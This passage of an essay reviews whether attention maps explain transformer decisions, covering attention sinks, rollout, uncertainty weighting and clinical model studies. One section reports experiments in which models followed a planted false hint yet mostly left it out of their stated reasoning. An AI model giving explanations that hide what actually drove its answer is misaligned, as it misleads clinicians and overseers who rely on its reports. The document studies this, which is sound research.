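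Very different weights can also produce the same output. Take three tokens with the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The third token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that such alternatives generally exist whenever a text has clearly more tokens than a head's value vectors have coordinates. BERT's value vectors have 64 coordinates per head, so for a 512-token text, the weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

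The same arithmetic made alternative maps easy to find in the 2019 experiments, and it has the same limits. When one token has nearly all the weight, the weights can't change much. The model may also be unable to produce most of the alternatives, because each row of weights comes from a single query with only 64 coordinates. Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect and calling the remainder "effective attention". In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers. However, the remainder can include negative numbers, so one can't read it as shares.

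### A late map is not a map of words

Only the first layer takes the words themselves as input. Suppose a note contains "no fever", and in the first layer the position of "fever" gives 0.8 of its attention to "no". The vector at "fever" then also contains information about the negation. If a head in the second layer attends to that position, the attention map will highlight the word "fever", although the head may be receiving the information that fever is absent.

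Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases. For each position and layer, they calculated how sensitive the vector was to each input token, as a share of its total sensitivity to all of them. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30 per cent of positions were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

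Their other main result is more favourable to attention maps. A linear transformation trained on other sentences could still identify the original word from the last layer's vector 93 per cent of the time, when choosing among the words of the same sentence. Most of the mixed-in context also came from nearby words. So a vector in a late layer can usually still be matched to the word that labels it on the map. But the vector can also contain a great deal of other information, and the map does not show how much of the attention was for the word and how much for its neighbours.

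### What bypasses the map

Each transformer layer adds its results to what was already there. In the notation used above, and leaving out normalisation, the equations that Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, give for one layer are

$$z_i=x_i+\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,f^{h}(x_j),\qquad x_i'=z_i+\psi(z_i)$$

The sum over $h$ adds the outputs of all the heads. The term $x_i$ on its own is the residual path, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. The function $\psi$ is the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately.

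Attention maps omit the residual path. If a position's old vector has length 10 and the heads together add a vector of length 1, the position hardly changes, but the map would look the same if they had added a vector of length 100. The residual path also explains how the invented sepsis model could rely on a printed heading that its map left blank. In the second layer, for example, a head could copy information from the heading "Sepsis pathway" to the position from which the model makes its decision. The residual path would then carry that information to the last layer, where no head needs to attend to the heading again, so a map of that layer would show nothing over it.

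The feed-forward layer does not move information between positions, but it can change how that information affects the answer. Suppose one of its units computes $\max(0,\,n+f-1)$, where $n$ is 1 if the vector contains a negation and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1 if it contains fever and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 only when both are present, so there is no natural way to divide its effect between "no" and "fever". The attention weights that brought the two together are the same whether the unit's output later determines the answer or has no effect on it.

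### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on an attention sink, a token with little meaning. In models that generate text, where each position can read only itself and earlier positions, the sink is usually the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that one of their standard models gave the first token 46.7 per cent of its attention on average, and 83 per cent in one layer. Barbero and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, giving the first token an average weight of at least 0.3.

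The main reason is that softmax weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to add at some position must still attend to something, and attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero adds little to the output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a simple task. When a trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, and everywhere else it must output zero. It can't output zero by shrinking the vectors of the ordinary tokens, because it needs them for the average. As the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its attention to the first token must therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger. The model can solve the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. The task is artificial, but real heads do something similar.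 Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

Barbero and colleagues give another reason why models benefit from idle heads. Repeated mixing makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and a head that attends mostly to a sink mixes less. They changed one word in a text, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the first token.

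Some sinks do carry information, however. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process images and found two kinds of sink that look identical on an attention map. The first kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so the heads attending to them added almost nothing. The second kind had value vectors of normal length, and heads used them to send the same information to many positions. Interventions confirmed the difference. Setting the value vector of a sink of the first kind to zero changed little, but giving it an ordinary vector, or removing the attention to it, disrupted the model's representations. Removing the contribution of the second kind had a clear effect.

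Edin and colleagues found heavy attention on brackets and line breaks in a medical coding model and suspected that those positions store information about neighbouring words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that punctuation contributes little in BERT. Both could be right about their own models, but the attention weights alone would not show whether they are.

Because of sinks, an accurate map of a current model's attention weights would often show one dark column and little else. A common response is to delete the column. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) traces an answer back through the model's written reasoning by following the largest attention weights. Before tracing, it sets the first token's weight to zero, reduces the weights of the most recent tokens and rescales the rest. The method gave better-calibrated confidence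 than others that need similar computation, but this does not establish that the traced tokens produced the answer.

Rescaling can also make a nearly inactive head appear to focus on a word. If a head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.03 to "fever" and 0.02 to everything else, deleting the first token and rescaling raises the weight on "fever" to 0.60. There are other sinks to remove too. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks across 11 model families that appear mainly in the middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers.

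Qiu and colleagues addressed the cause by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that can shut the head off directly. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the models performed slightly better. Their attention maps would be easier to look at, but the gate is another factor the maps omit, so a map may show a vivid pattern for a head that is switched off.

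Sinks contain information about how reliable an answer is. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from the few highest sink scores in each head, without recording which words the scores belonged to. Across seven sets of questions and four models, it did better than earlier attention-based detectors in the vast majority of comparisons. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which are the ones that affect the computation. Binkowski and colleagues caution that they have not shown that sinks cause the errors. A hospital could use such a score to flag answers for checking, but the score would not show a doctor which part of the note led to the answer.

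### Consequences for uncertainty weighting

*UAT-LITE* measures $U$ at the embedding and reuses it in later layers, so $U$ matches a position's content only in the first layer. By the sixth layer, according to Brunner and colleagues' median, more than 85 per cent of the position's sensitivity is to other tokens. If "fever" had a high $U$, a penalty on its position would also suppress the information from "no" that had moved there. If an uncertain word had passed its content to a neighbour with a low $U$, the penalty would miss that content. Measuring $U$ again at every layer would match the penalty to the current content, but $U$ would then describe a mixture of tokens and be harder to present as the uncertainty of a word.

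The default version has a more specific problem because it softens each position's attention according to that position's own $U$. BERT makes its decision from the classification token, which is the same token in the same place in every text. Its embedding is therefore always the same, and its $U$ varies only through sampling error. As a result, the method softens this token's attention to the note by the same factor whether the note is routine or full of obscure terms. The uncertainty of the note's words can affect the decision only indirectly, by changing how other positions gather information in earlier layers.

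Softening also takes attention away from sinks. A head might give a sink 0.90 of its attention and share the other 0.10 equally among 100 words. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a $U$ of 0.2 at the reading position, the method multiplies every logit by 0.905. The sink's weight falls to 0.825, and the words now share 0.175. If the sink's value vector is near zero, the head's output grows by about 75 per cent, so the penalty has partly activated a head that was nearly idle. The subtractive formula of MedBayes-Lite moves less attention. Even if the sink's $U$ were 0.2 higher than that of the words, the sink's weight would fall only to 0.891.

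Comparing the two attention patterns would hardly reveal the change, because the sink dominates both and their cosine similarity is above 0.999. The high similarities that *UAT-LITE* reports are therefore weak evidence that the heads' outputs stayed the same. Accuracy on most tasks stayed about the same, so any change in the outputs was probably harmless there, but nobody has measured what uncertainty weighting does to sinks. The method has also been tried only on BERT-type models. *UAT-LITE* leaves models that generate text, where sinks are strongest, to future work.

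### Attempts to repair the map

The best-known repair follows attention back through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two versions. Both average the heads of a layer and allow for the residual path by giving each position an extra share of itself:

$$A=0.5\,W_{\text{att}}+0.5\,I$$

where $W_{\text{att}}$ is the grid of attention weights and $I$ stands for a position keeping its own content. Attention rollout multiplies these grids together, layer by layer, which adds up all the routes by which a word could reach a position.

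In the "no fever" example, the position of "fever" gave 0.8 to "no" and 0.2 to itself in the first layer. Including the residual share changes these weights to 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose that, after the same correction, the position of "no" gives 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to "fever". In the second layer, "fever" gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to "no", which become 0.95 and 0.05. Rollout then gives "no" a score of $0.95\times0.4+0.05\times0.7=0.415$, compared with 0.1 in the second layer's raw map.

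The other version, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow through them from each word to the final position. Abnar and Zuidema tested both versions on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared the scores with gradients and with the effect of blanking out each word. They then repeated the gradient comparison on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews.

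| Rank correlation of final-layer scores | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb task, effect of blanking out words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb task, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Film reviews (DistilBERT), gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The improvement on the verb task is large, but raw attention in the first layer already correlated at 0.69 with the blanking test. Much of what rollout recovers may be information that later layers' maps lose through mixing. None of the three methods was much use on the film reviews, a more realistic task.

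Rollout corrects only some of these omissions. It accounts for mixing across layers and gives the residual path a fixed half share, but it ignores the feed-forward layers and the length of the value vectors, so it counts an idle sink in full. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses rollout to study transformers that predict a number, states that "influence" in its analysis refers to the rollout calculation and not to what happens to the model's internal vectors. Rollout also gives the same scores whichever answer one wants to explain.

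Rollout has performed poorly on larger models. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to a model that generates text and compared it with its own method, which changes the attention that tokens receive and records the effect on the prediction. On questions from SQuAD, it reports an average precision of 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for its own method. Edin and colleagues similarly found that rollout scarcely agreed with medical coders. *AtMan* did not test attention flow because it requires too much computation for large models, with the work increasing 16-fold when the length of a text doubles.

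Other repairs bring in the answer. Relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine gradients with attention. For each layer, token $i$ gets the score

$$H_i=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Bigr)$$

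where $\lambda_i$ is a softened attention weight (not the penalty strength), $v_{ic}$ is coordinate $c$ of the token's value vector, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to that coordinate of the attention output. A sink with a tiny value vector now scores close to zero, and so does a token whose vector has no bearing on the answer.

Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an existing faithfulness test, which masks words at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. A method with higher scores on average kept more words, which improved its result. In the half of the test that keeps highly scored words, random scores kept about 80 words of a film review and outperformed all the established methods compared, none of which kept more than 21. Huang and Chan's corrected test makes all methods keep the same expected share of the text.

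They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. One part of the test removes the words that a method scores highly and measures how much the output changes. Attention from the last layer was not meaningfully better than random scores on this part (0.768 against 0.779 on one model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other). Their combined method came first on both models, with 0.919 and 0.520, but its lead on the second is tiny. The other part keeps the highly scored words and measures how well they preserve the output. Attention clearly beat random scores (0.493 against 0.427, and 0.461 against 0.365) and did about as well as the gradient methods. No method was best throughout, and most beat random scores only when more than half the text remained.

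Attention weights help find words that are sufficient for an answer, even in current models. But apart from intervening on the model itself, no available repair is reliable enough for a hospital to use as the standard for checking an attention map.

### What attention does explain

Attention deserves study for a reason that none of these failures removes: it is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. If a word affects the answer given at another position, some head must have read it, directly or through intermediate positions. Barbero and colleagues turned this into a limit on influence:

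$$\Bigl\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\Bigr\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

The left side measures how sensitive the final vector at position $j$ is to a small change in token $i$. The right side adds up all routes from $i$ to $j$ through the $L$ layers. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, summed over heads and accounting for the residual path. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify its input.

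Rollout computes this sum, apart from the constant and the details of the averaging. Attention weights can therefore help to rule a word out. If all its routes to the answer have almost no weight, the word has little influence, unless the layers amplify strongly. Even a $C$ of 2 allows amplification by a factor of 4,096 over 12 layers. The derivation also treats the weights as fixed, although changing a word also changes the weights. A high sum doesn't show that a word has influence, because the sum is only an upper limit.

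A single head can have a clear function. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the preceding token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. The attention map is a good guide to this mechanism only because they also examined the value vectors and compared many positions. On a text without apostrophes, the head's map would reveal little about its function.

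Removing attention heads shows which ones a model needs. Brunner and colleagues cite two 2019 studies that found only a small number of heads had a relevant effect on the output, and Kobayashi and colleagues note that removing some heads can improve performance. A map averaged over all heads therefore combines a few heads that affect the output with many that have little effect on it. To explain one behaviour, a researcher would first look for the heads whose removal breaks it and then examine where those heads attend.

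Recent work explains why a head attends where it does. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key vectors are short but point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so they attract attention whatever the text contains. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to suppress some inputs and pass on others. The product of its query and key matrices developed one dominant direction, which amplified the feature that marked an input for suppression. Both explanations rest on parameters that researchers can inspect and change.

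Such explanations may not carry over from one model to another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, and concluded that other models form sinks without one or another of them. Because the same visible pattern can have different causes in different models, a hospital that replaces its model would have to repeat the analysis. An explanation might also stop holding within a single model when uncertainty weighting is added, because the weighting changes attention after training. One could test this by removing the important heads one at a time, with and without the penalty, and checking whether each still has the same function.

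## Studies of current clinical language models

### Ranking words by attention

Clinical researchers still publish attention maps as a guide to what their models rely on, usually for a handful of patients. *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Before an operation, anaesthetists assign the patient a physical status class, from I for a healthy person to V for one close to death. Chen, Ruan and colleagues trained LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to assign this class from hospital records. Their data came from 24,491 patients at one hospital in Taiwan. On the 4,899 patients held back for testing, the model chose the recorded class 78.0 per cent of the time. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, got 81.5 per cent right from weighted word counts.

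To see what the model focused on, the team averaged the attention weights of all heads in the last layer, joined word pieces into whole words, and ranked the words by the attention they received from the position that outputs the class. For one class III patient, the top 30 included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". The paper says the maps "further confirm" that the model focuses on such terms, but it also notes that some high-ranking words were administrative and calls the analysis exploratory. It is safer to treat the analysis as exploratory, since a last-layer average combines active heads with idle ones, and each position already contains information from other words.

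Two anaesthesiologists checked the model's written explanations for 40 patients without seeing the predicted class. They found no invented details in 86 per cent of ratings, and in 91 per cent they judged the explanation consistent with the classification principles. However, a separate prompt produced these explanations, and the training had covered only the class labels. The anaesthesiologists did not rate the attention maps, and the team did not delete "cirrhosis" or any other high-ranking word to see whether the class changed.

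The team did leave out the anaesthesia plan, for a different purpose, and accuracy fell from 78.0 to 73.4 per cent. Anaesthetists choose the plan partly according to how ill they think the patient is, so it can reveal the class, much as the printed heading did in the invented sepsis case. The words that the paper picks out from its maps are illnesses, abnormal findings and an age, so a doctor who saw them would have no reason to suspect that the plan mattered.

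In *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast monthly case numbers from a short prompt. They measured how its last layer divided attention among the date, the disease and the outcome. But the model also receives the year and month through a separate channel that joins after the transformer, so attention on the date can't measure how much the date matters to the forecast.

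*Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, on a Norwegian model for diagnosis codes, shows the model's attention for one synthetic note. It interprets the fairly even spread of attention as a sign of comprehensive understanding, and the peaks on words like "bleeding" as a sign that those words are important. Since it treats both patterns as favourable, it is hard to see what attention map would be evidence against the model. *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement* describes attention scores as the relative importance of tokens. Two physicians reviewed 20 patient records for that study, but they assessed the model's predictions and written justifications rather than its attention scores. An article for clinicians, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, also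 says that attention lets a model focus on critical symptoms or laboratory values and ignore less relevant data.

Deletion tests on general-purpose models suggest that attention maps are sometimes faithful, depending on the model and the task. *ICE* (2026) compares the words an explanation highlights with randomly chosen ones. In one set of its results, attention in Llama 3.2 beat random words 86.4 per cent of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 53.2 per cent of the time on short film reviews. Gradients are not a safe substitute, because most of the explanations that did worse than random words, which happened in 18 of the 56 English set-ups that used deletion, were gradient explanations. Across three models, agreement with human highlighting had almost no correlation with faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value).

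### Linking a summary to its source

Attention is better suited to summaries than to risk classes, because a reader can check which part of the record a summary sentence came from. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen et al., 2026) presents CLINTRACE, a method that links each sentence of a generated summary to its source and flags sentences that may not have one. It requires no training because it uses attention weights the model already computes.

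For every token the model generates, CLINTRACE takes the attention to each token of the source document and averages it over all layers and heads. It adds up these averages within each source sentence and keeps the largest total:

$$c_t=\max_j\sum_{i\in S_j}\bar a_t(i)$$

Here $\bar a_t(i)$ is the average attention from generated token $t$ to source token $i$, and $S_j$ is the set of tokens in source sentence $j$. CLINTRACE matches each generated token to the source sentence with the largest total. If enough tokens in a generated sentence match the same source sentence, it links the two sentences. It also combines the values of $c_t$ into a groundedness score for the generated sentence, for instance by averaging them.

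Yan and colleagues tested the method on 1,603 radiology reports and 1,662 online consultations, using Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has medical training. The team used a third model, Claude Opus 4.6, to label which source sentences supported each generated sentence and whether that support was complete, and checked 100 of the labels by hand. The F1 scores in the table are for cases without images. For detecting unsupported sentences, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

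| | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Source links in radiology reports (F1): attention | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Best other method | 34.9 | 36.3 |
| Random links | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Source links in consultations (F1): attention | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| Best other method | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| Random links | 31.0 | 30.3 |
| Detecting unsupported sentences (AUROC): attention | 0.586 | 0.767 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.697 | 0.764 |

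The source links are impressive, although the baselines were weak. These were asking the model for its own citations and comparing embeddings from the model itself or from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. For detecting unsupported sentences, the team used a dedicated sentence-similarity model, which did as well as attention or better. That model might also have been a stronger baseline for finding sources, but the team did not try it there.

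Withholding the least grounded 20 per cent of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of fully supported ones from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. Of the 3,000 sentences in this test, 1,150 lacked full support. The withheld fifth must have contained about 490 of these, so a doctor would still see about 660 without a warning. With Qwen3, the improvement was only two or three percentage points.

Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training gives a model more useful attention patterns. They may be right, but the two models also belong to different generations of the Qwen family, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training.

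A simpler explanation for part of the result is that groundedness may predict errors partly because it indicates how late a sentence comes. In the four examples in the paper's appendix, groundedness mostly falls from the beginning of a summary to its end. The team attributes this to attention being spread more thinly as the text grows, since newly generated words take a share of the same fixed total. In the two consultation examples, the sentence the model made up was also the last one. Testing sentence position alone as a predictor would show how much of the 0.767 remains to be explained. In one radiology example, the highest score, 0.035, went to the bare heading "IMPRESSION:", which has no source in the findings.

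### Finding unsupported words

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, looked for errors at the level of single tokens. They used 100 discharge summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model. Two medical experts had marked every statement that the hospital record did not support. The marked passages made up 7.3 per cent of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.05 per cent in the generated ones. (An unsupported statement in a doctor's summary may well be true, since the doctor could know things that are not in the record.)

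A language model reads each finished summary twice, once together with the hospital record and once without it. From these two runs, Xiao and colleagues collect up to 454 measurements per token, or 886 for the largest models. More than a third of them describe attention. Two of the basic ones are

$$H_i=-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij},\qquad G_i=\sum_{j\in\text{record}}\alpha_{ij}$$

$H_i$ measures how widely a head spreads its attention from position $i$. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and about 4.6 when 100 tokens share it equally. $G_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the hospital record. Other measurements track how a head's attention changes between layers and how much of the record reaches each depth, as estimated by rollout. A separate classifier then learns from the experts' marks how to combine all the measurements.

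The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. On the doctors' summaries, flagging tokens at random would score about 0.07. With Mistral-7B, Reverse Probing scored 0.60 and the best of eight existing methods scored 0.09. With BioMistral-7B, a medical version, the scores were 0.55 and 0.13. The gap was smaller on the generated summaries, where the scores with Mistral-7B were 0.31 and 0.21.

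Two of the eight rival methods depend on attention, including the attention chain of Li and colleagues. On the two medical models for which the paper gives full results, they scored between 0.08 and 0.10 on the doctors' summaries, so attention alone was barely better than guessing. However, the comparison favours Reverse Probing, because only it learned from the experts' marks. The test sets were also small. If 80 per cent of the summaries are used for training, 20 summaries are left for testing, with about 57 marked passages in the doctors' set and 23 in the generated one.

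The most consistent predictor was the change in the model's overall output scores when the record was removed. It ranked among the 20 most useful measurements in 47 of 48 combinations of model, data and feature set with one type of classifier, and in all 48 with another. Attention also contributed, but every version of the classifier included some attention measurements, so it is unclear how much worse the method would be without them. Medical training brought no clear benefit here. Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, gave the best results on both sets, which does not fit well with Yan and colleagues' suggestion.

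### Why a useful signal may explain nothing

When a model writes "Right PICC line terminates in low SVC" in a summary, it is restating a sentence about a catheter from the radiology report. Some attention head has to attend to that sentence, so average attention has a good chance of pointing to it. A risk class or a diagnosis has no single source sentence, because it depends on many findings, on how later layers combine them, and on what the model learned in training. Accurate source links in summaries are therefore weak evidence that an attention map can explain a classification.

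Even in a summary, a correct link does not show that the model used the source properly. Of the HuatuoGPT sentences that CLINTRACE linked to the right sources, 37 per cent were still not fully supported. In one of the paper's examples, fluid had decreased around the right lung and was unchanged around the left, but Qwen3's summary described the fluid as "stable or decreased". The sources of that description are easy to find, but the attention weights don't show how the model wrongly merged the two facts.

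Predicting errors is even easier, because a predictor only has to be right more often than chance over many sentences. If a model's first sentences are nearly always correct and its last ones are often wrong, any quantity that falls towards the end of the text will predict errors. Attention to the source could be one such quantity, even if raising it would not change the text. Like the sink scores of Binkowski and colleagues, such a signal can help a doctor decide what to check first, but it does not explain why the model wrote what it did.

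One could test whether a linked source sentence matters by deleting it and generating the summary again. If the claim about the catheter disappears, the model needed that sentence. Yan and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their method as correlational. Xiao and colleagues came closer by removing the whole record and measuring the effect on each token, which shows how much a token depends on the record but not which part it depends on. Removing one sentence at a time would show which part, but would require an extra run for each sentence.

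### Do the reasons a model gives drive its answer?

Many clinical systems now explain their answers in words, without an attention map. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested such explanations with 150 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked the model again. If the answer changed, they counted the deleted concept as a real cause of the original answer. The experiment does not use attention weights, so it measures only the faithfulness of the stated reasons.

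The six models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Removing a cited concept changed the answer in only 23.3 per cent of cases. The share was 19.2 per cent for symptoms and 31.8 per cent for anatomical terms. The symptom figure is based on 156 concepts and has a margin of error of about six points, so the true share for symptoms may be no lower than the overall share.

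The percentage can be low even when the model used the other concepts. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia when its evidence adds up to at least 3, and fever, cough and crackles in the lungs each count for 2. Deleting any one of them lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the diagnosis stays the same and the test classes all three as unused, although the model used every one. Exam questions, particularly easy ones, often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Measuring how far the probability of an answer falls would be more sensitive than checking whether the answer changes.

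Chance can distort the result in the other direction. When the team asked the models each question ten times with nothing deleted, using a setting that adds randomness, the answers sometimes changed. The team does not report whether the deletion runs used the same setting. If they did, some of the apparent causes are just random variation in the models' answers.

| Model | Concepts whose deletion changed the answer | Repeat runs that departed from the usual answer, nothing deleted |
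|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |

For OpenBioLLM the two figures are almost the same, so its result could be entirely noise. For MedGemma and DeepSeek, deletion clearly had an effect. Noise may also help explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox, in which deletions changed the answer 39.8 per cent of the time when the original answer was wrong and 21.2 per cent when it was right. Models tend to answer less consistently on questions that are difficult for them, so those answers would change more often whatever was deleted.

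It is also not obvious what the team deleted in the paper's worked example. GPT-4o-mini cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" for a newborn with facial and heart abnormalities, and the test counted both as causes. But both are conclusions the model drew, and neither appears in the paper's summary of the case. Bolla and colleagues also acknowledge that a deletion can make the text less coherent or leave similar clues behind, and that exam questions differ from real notes. They treat their scores as a way to screen models, not to certify them.

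The study still gives good grounds for not accepting a model's stated reasons at face value. Two models could agree on an answer 94 per cent of the time while sharing only 9 per cent of their cited concepts. At least for the more consistent models, most cited concepts could be removed one at a time without changing the answer.

### Models that show no attention weights

Users of the leading commercial models can't see the attention weights. A hospital that uses one of these models through its normal interface can't draw an attention map, compute gradients or add an uncertainty penalty. It can only change the input and observe the output, but that is enough for several tests of faithfulness.

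Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran such tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to explain its answer in up to five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The team then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10 per cent of the steps. Afolabi and colleagues call this figure a lower bound because, as in the pneumonia example, a model may have used the deleted evidence but still give the same answer if other clues duplicate it.

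They also report that removing steps corrected answers more often than it spoiled them, which they take as further evidence of unfaithfulness. However, they are comparing the share of the few wrong answers that were corrected with the share of the many right answers that were spoiled. ChatGPT originally got only 8 questions wrong and 92 right. Removing steps lowered overall accuracy by one to five points, depending on the model, so the quoted passages were of some use.

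The clearest results came from adding a false hint, a line at the end of the prompt that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. This is strong evidence of unfaithfulness because the team knew what had changed the answers and could check whether the explanations included it. A similar test with a misleading pattern in the position of the correct answers had hardly any effect, so models that follow one misleading cue do not necessarily follow others.

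A hospital could run the same test on its own notes, for example by adding a colleague's mistaken suggestion and checking whether the explanation mentions its influence on the answer. When testing deletions, it should also run the unchanged note through the model several times to measure how often the answer varies anyway. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade such models, calls faithfulness the clearest gap. It recommends extending Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test from multiple-choice answers to free-text lists of possible diagnoses.

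### Where a model registers doubt

Researchers who can see inside a model have a more direct way to study phrases like "possible viral infection", the kind of cue that uncertainty weighting was meant to catch. They can compare what the model computes for a hedged statement and for a confident one. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, proposed a measure for this, the average distance between the two internal vectors at each layer $\ell$:

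$$\text{MSU}^{(\ell)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert h_i^{(\ell,\text{certain})}-h_i^{(\ell,\text{uncertain})}\bigr\rVert$$

Sridhar and colleagues applied a distance measure to 3,114 pairs of inputs in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The distance grew with depth in all three models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 2.67 in the first layer to 31.96 in the last. They concluded that models encode linguistic uncertainty progressively, and most strongly in the late layers.

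The experiment does not support that conclusion. The abstract describes clinical statements, but the sentences come from a collection of persuasive claims on general topics, and the paper's example concerns online privacy. The model receives a sentence with a gap and two options, "A) Must" and "B) Might". The two versions of the input differ only in the final letter, A or B. The experiment measures at the last token, so it compares the model's vectors for two different letters, after a text that contains both the confident word and the hedged one. The distance between the vectors should also grow somewhat with depth whatever the inputs mean, because each layer adds to the vector and longer vectors can lie further apart.

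AVERSION of the test that swapped the letters, added pairs of options unrelated to certainty, and divided the distance by the length of the vectors would address these problems. A clinical version would use real notes that differ only in a phrase, such as "possible viral infection" and "confirmed viral infection". The token uncertainty $U$ of "infection" could not distinguish the two, but the vectors in later layers might.

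A difference between vectors would not prove that the model uses it. Sridhar and colleagues mention activation patching, which could test this by copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Researchers could copy the vector at "infection" from the "confirmed" note into the same layer for the "possible" note and see whether the model's probability of infection rises. Repeating this at each layer would show where, if anywhere, the doctor's doubt affects the answer.
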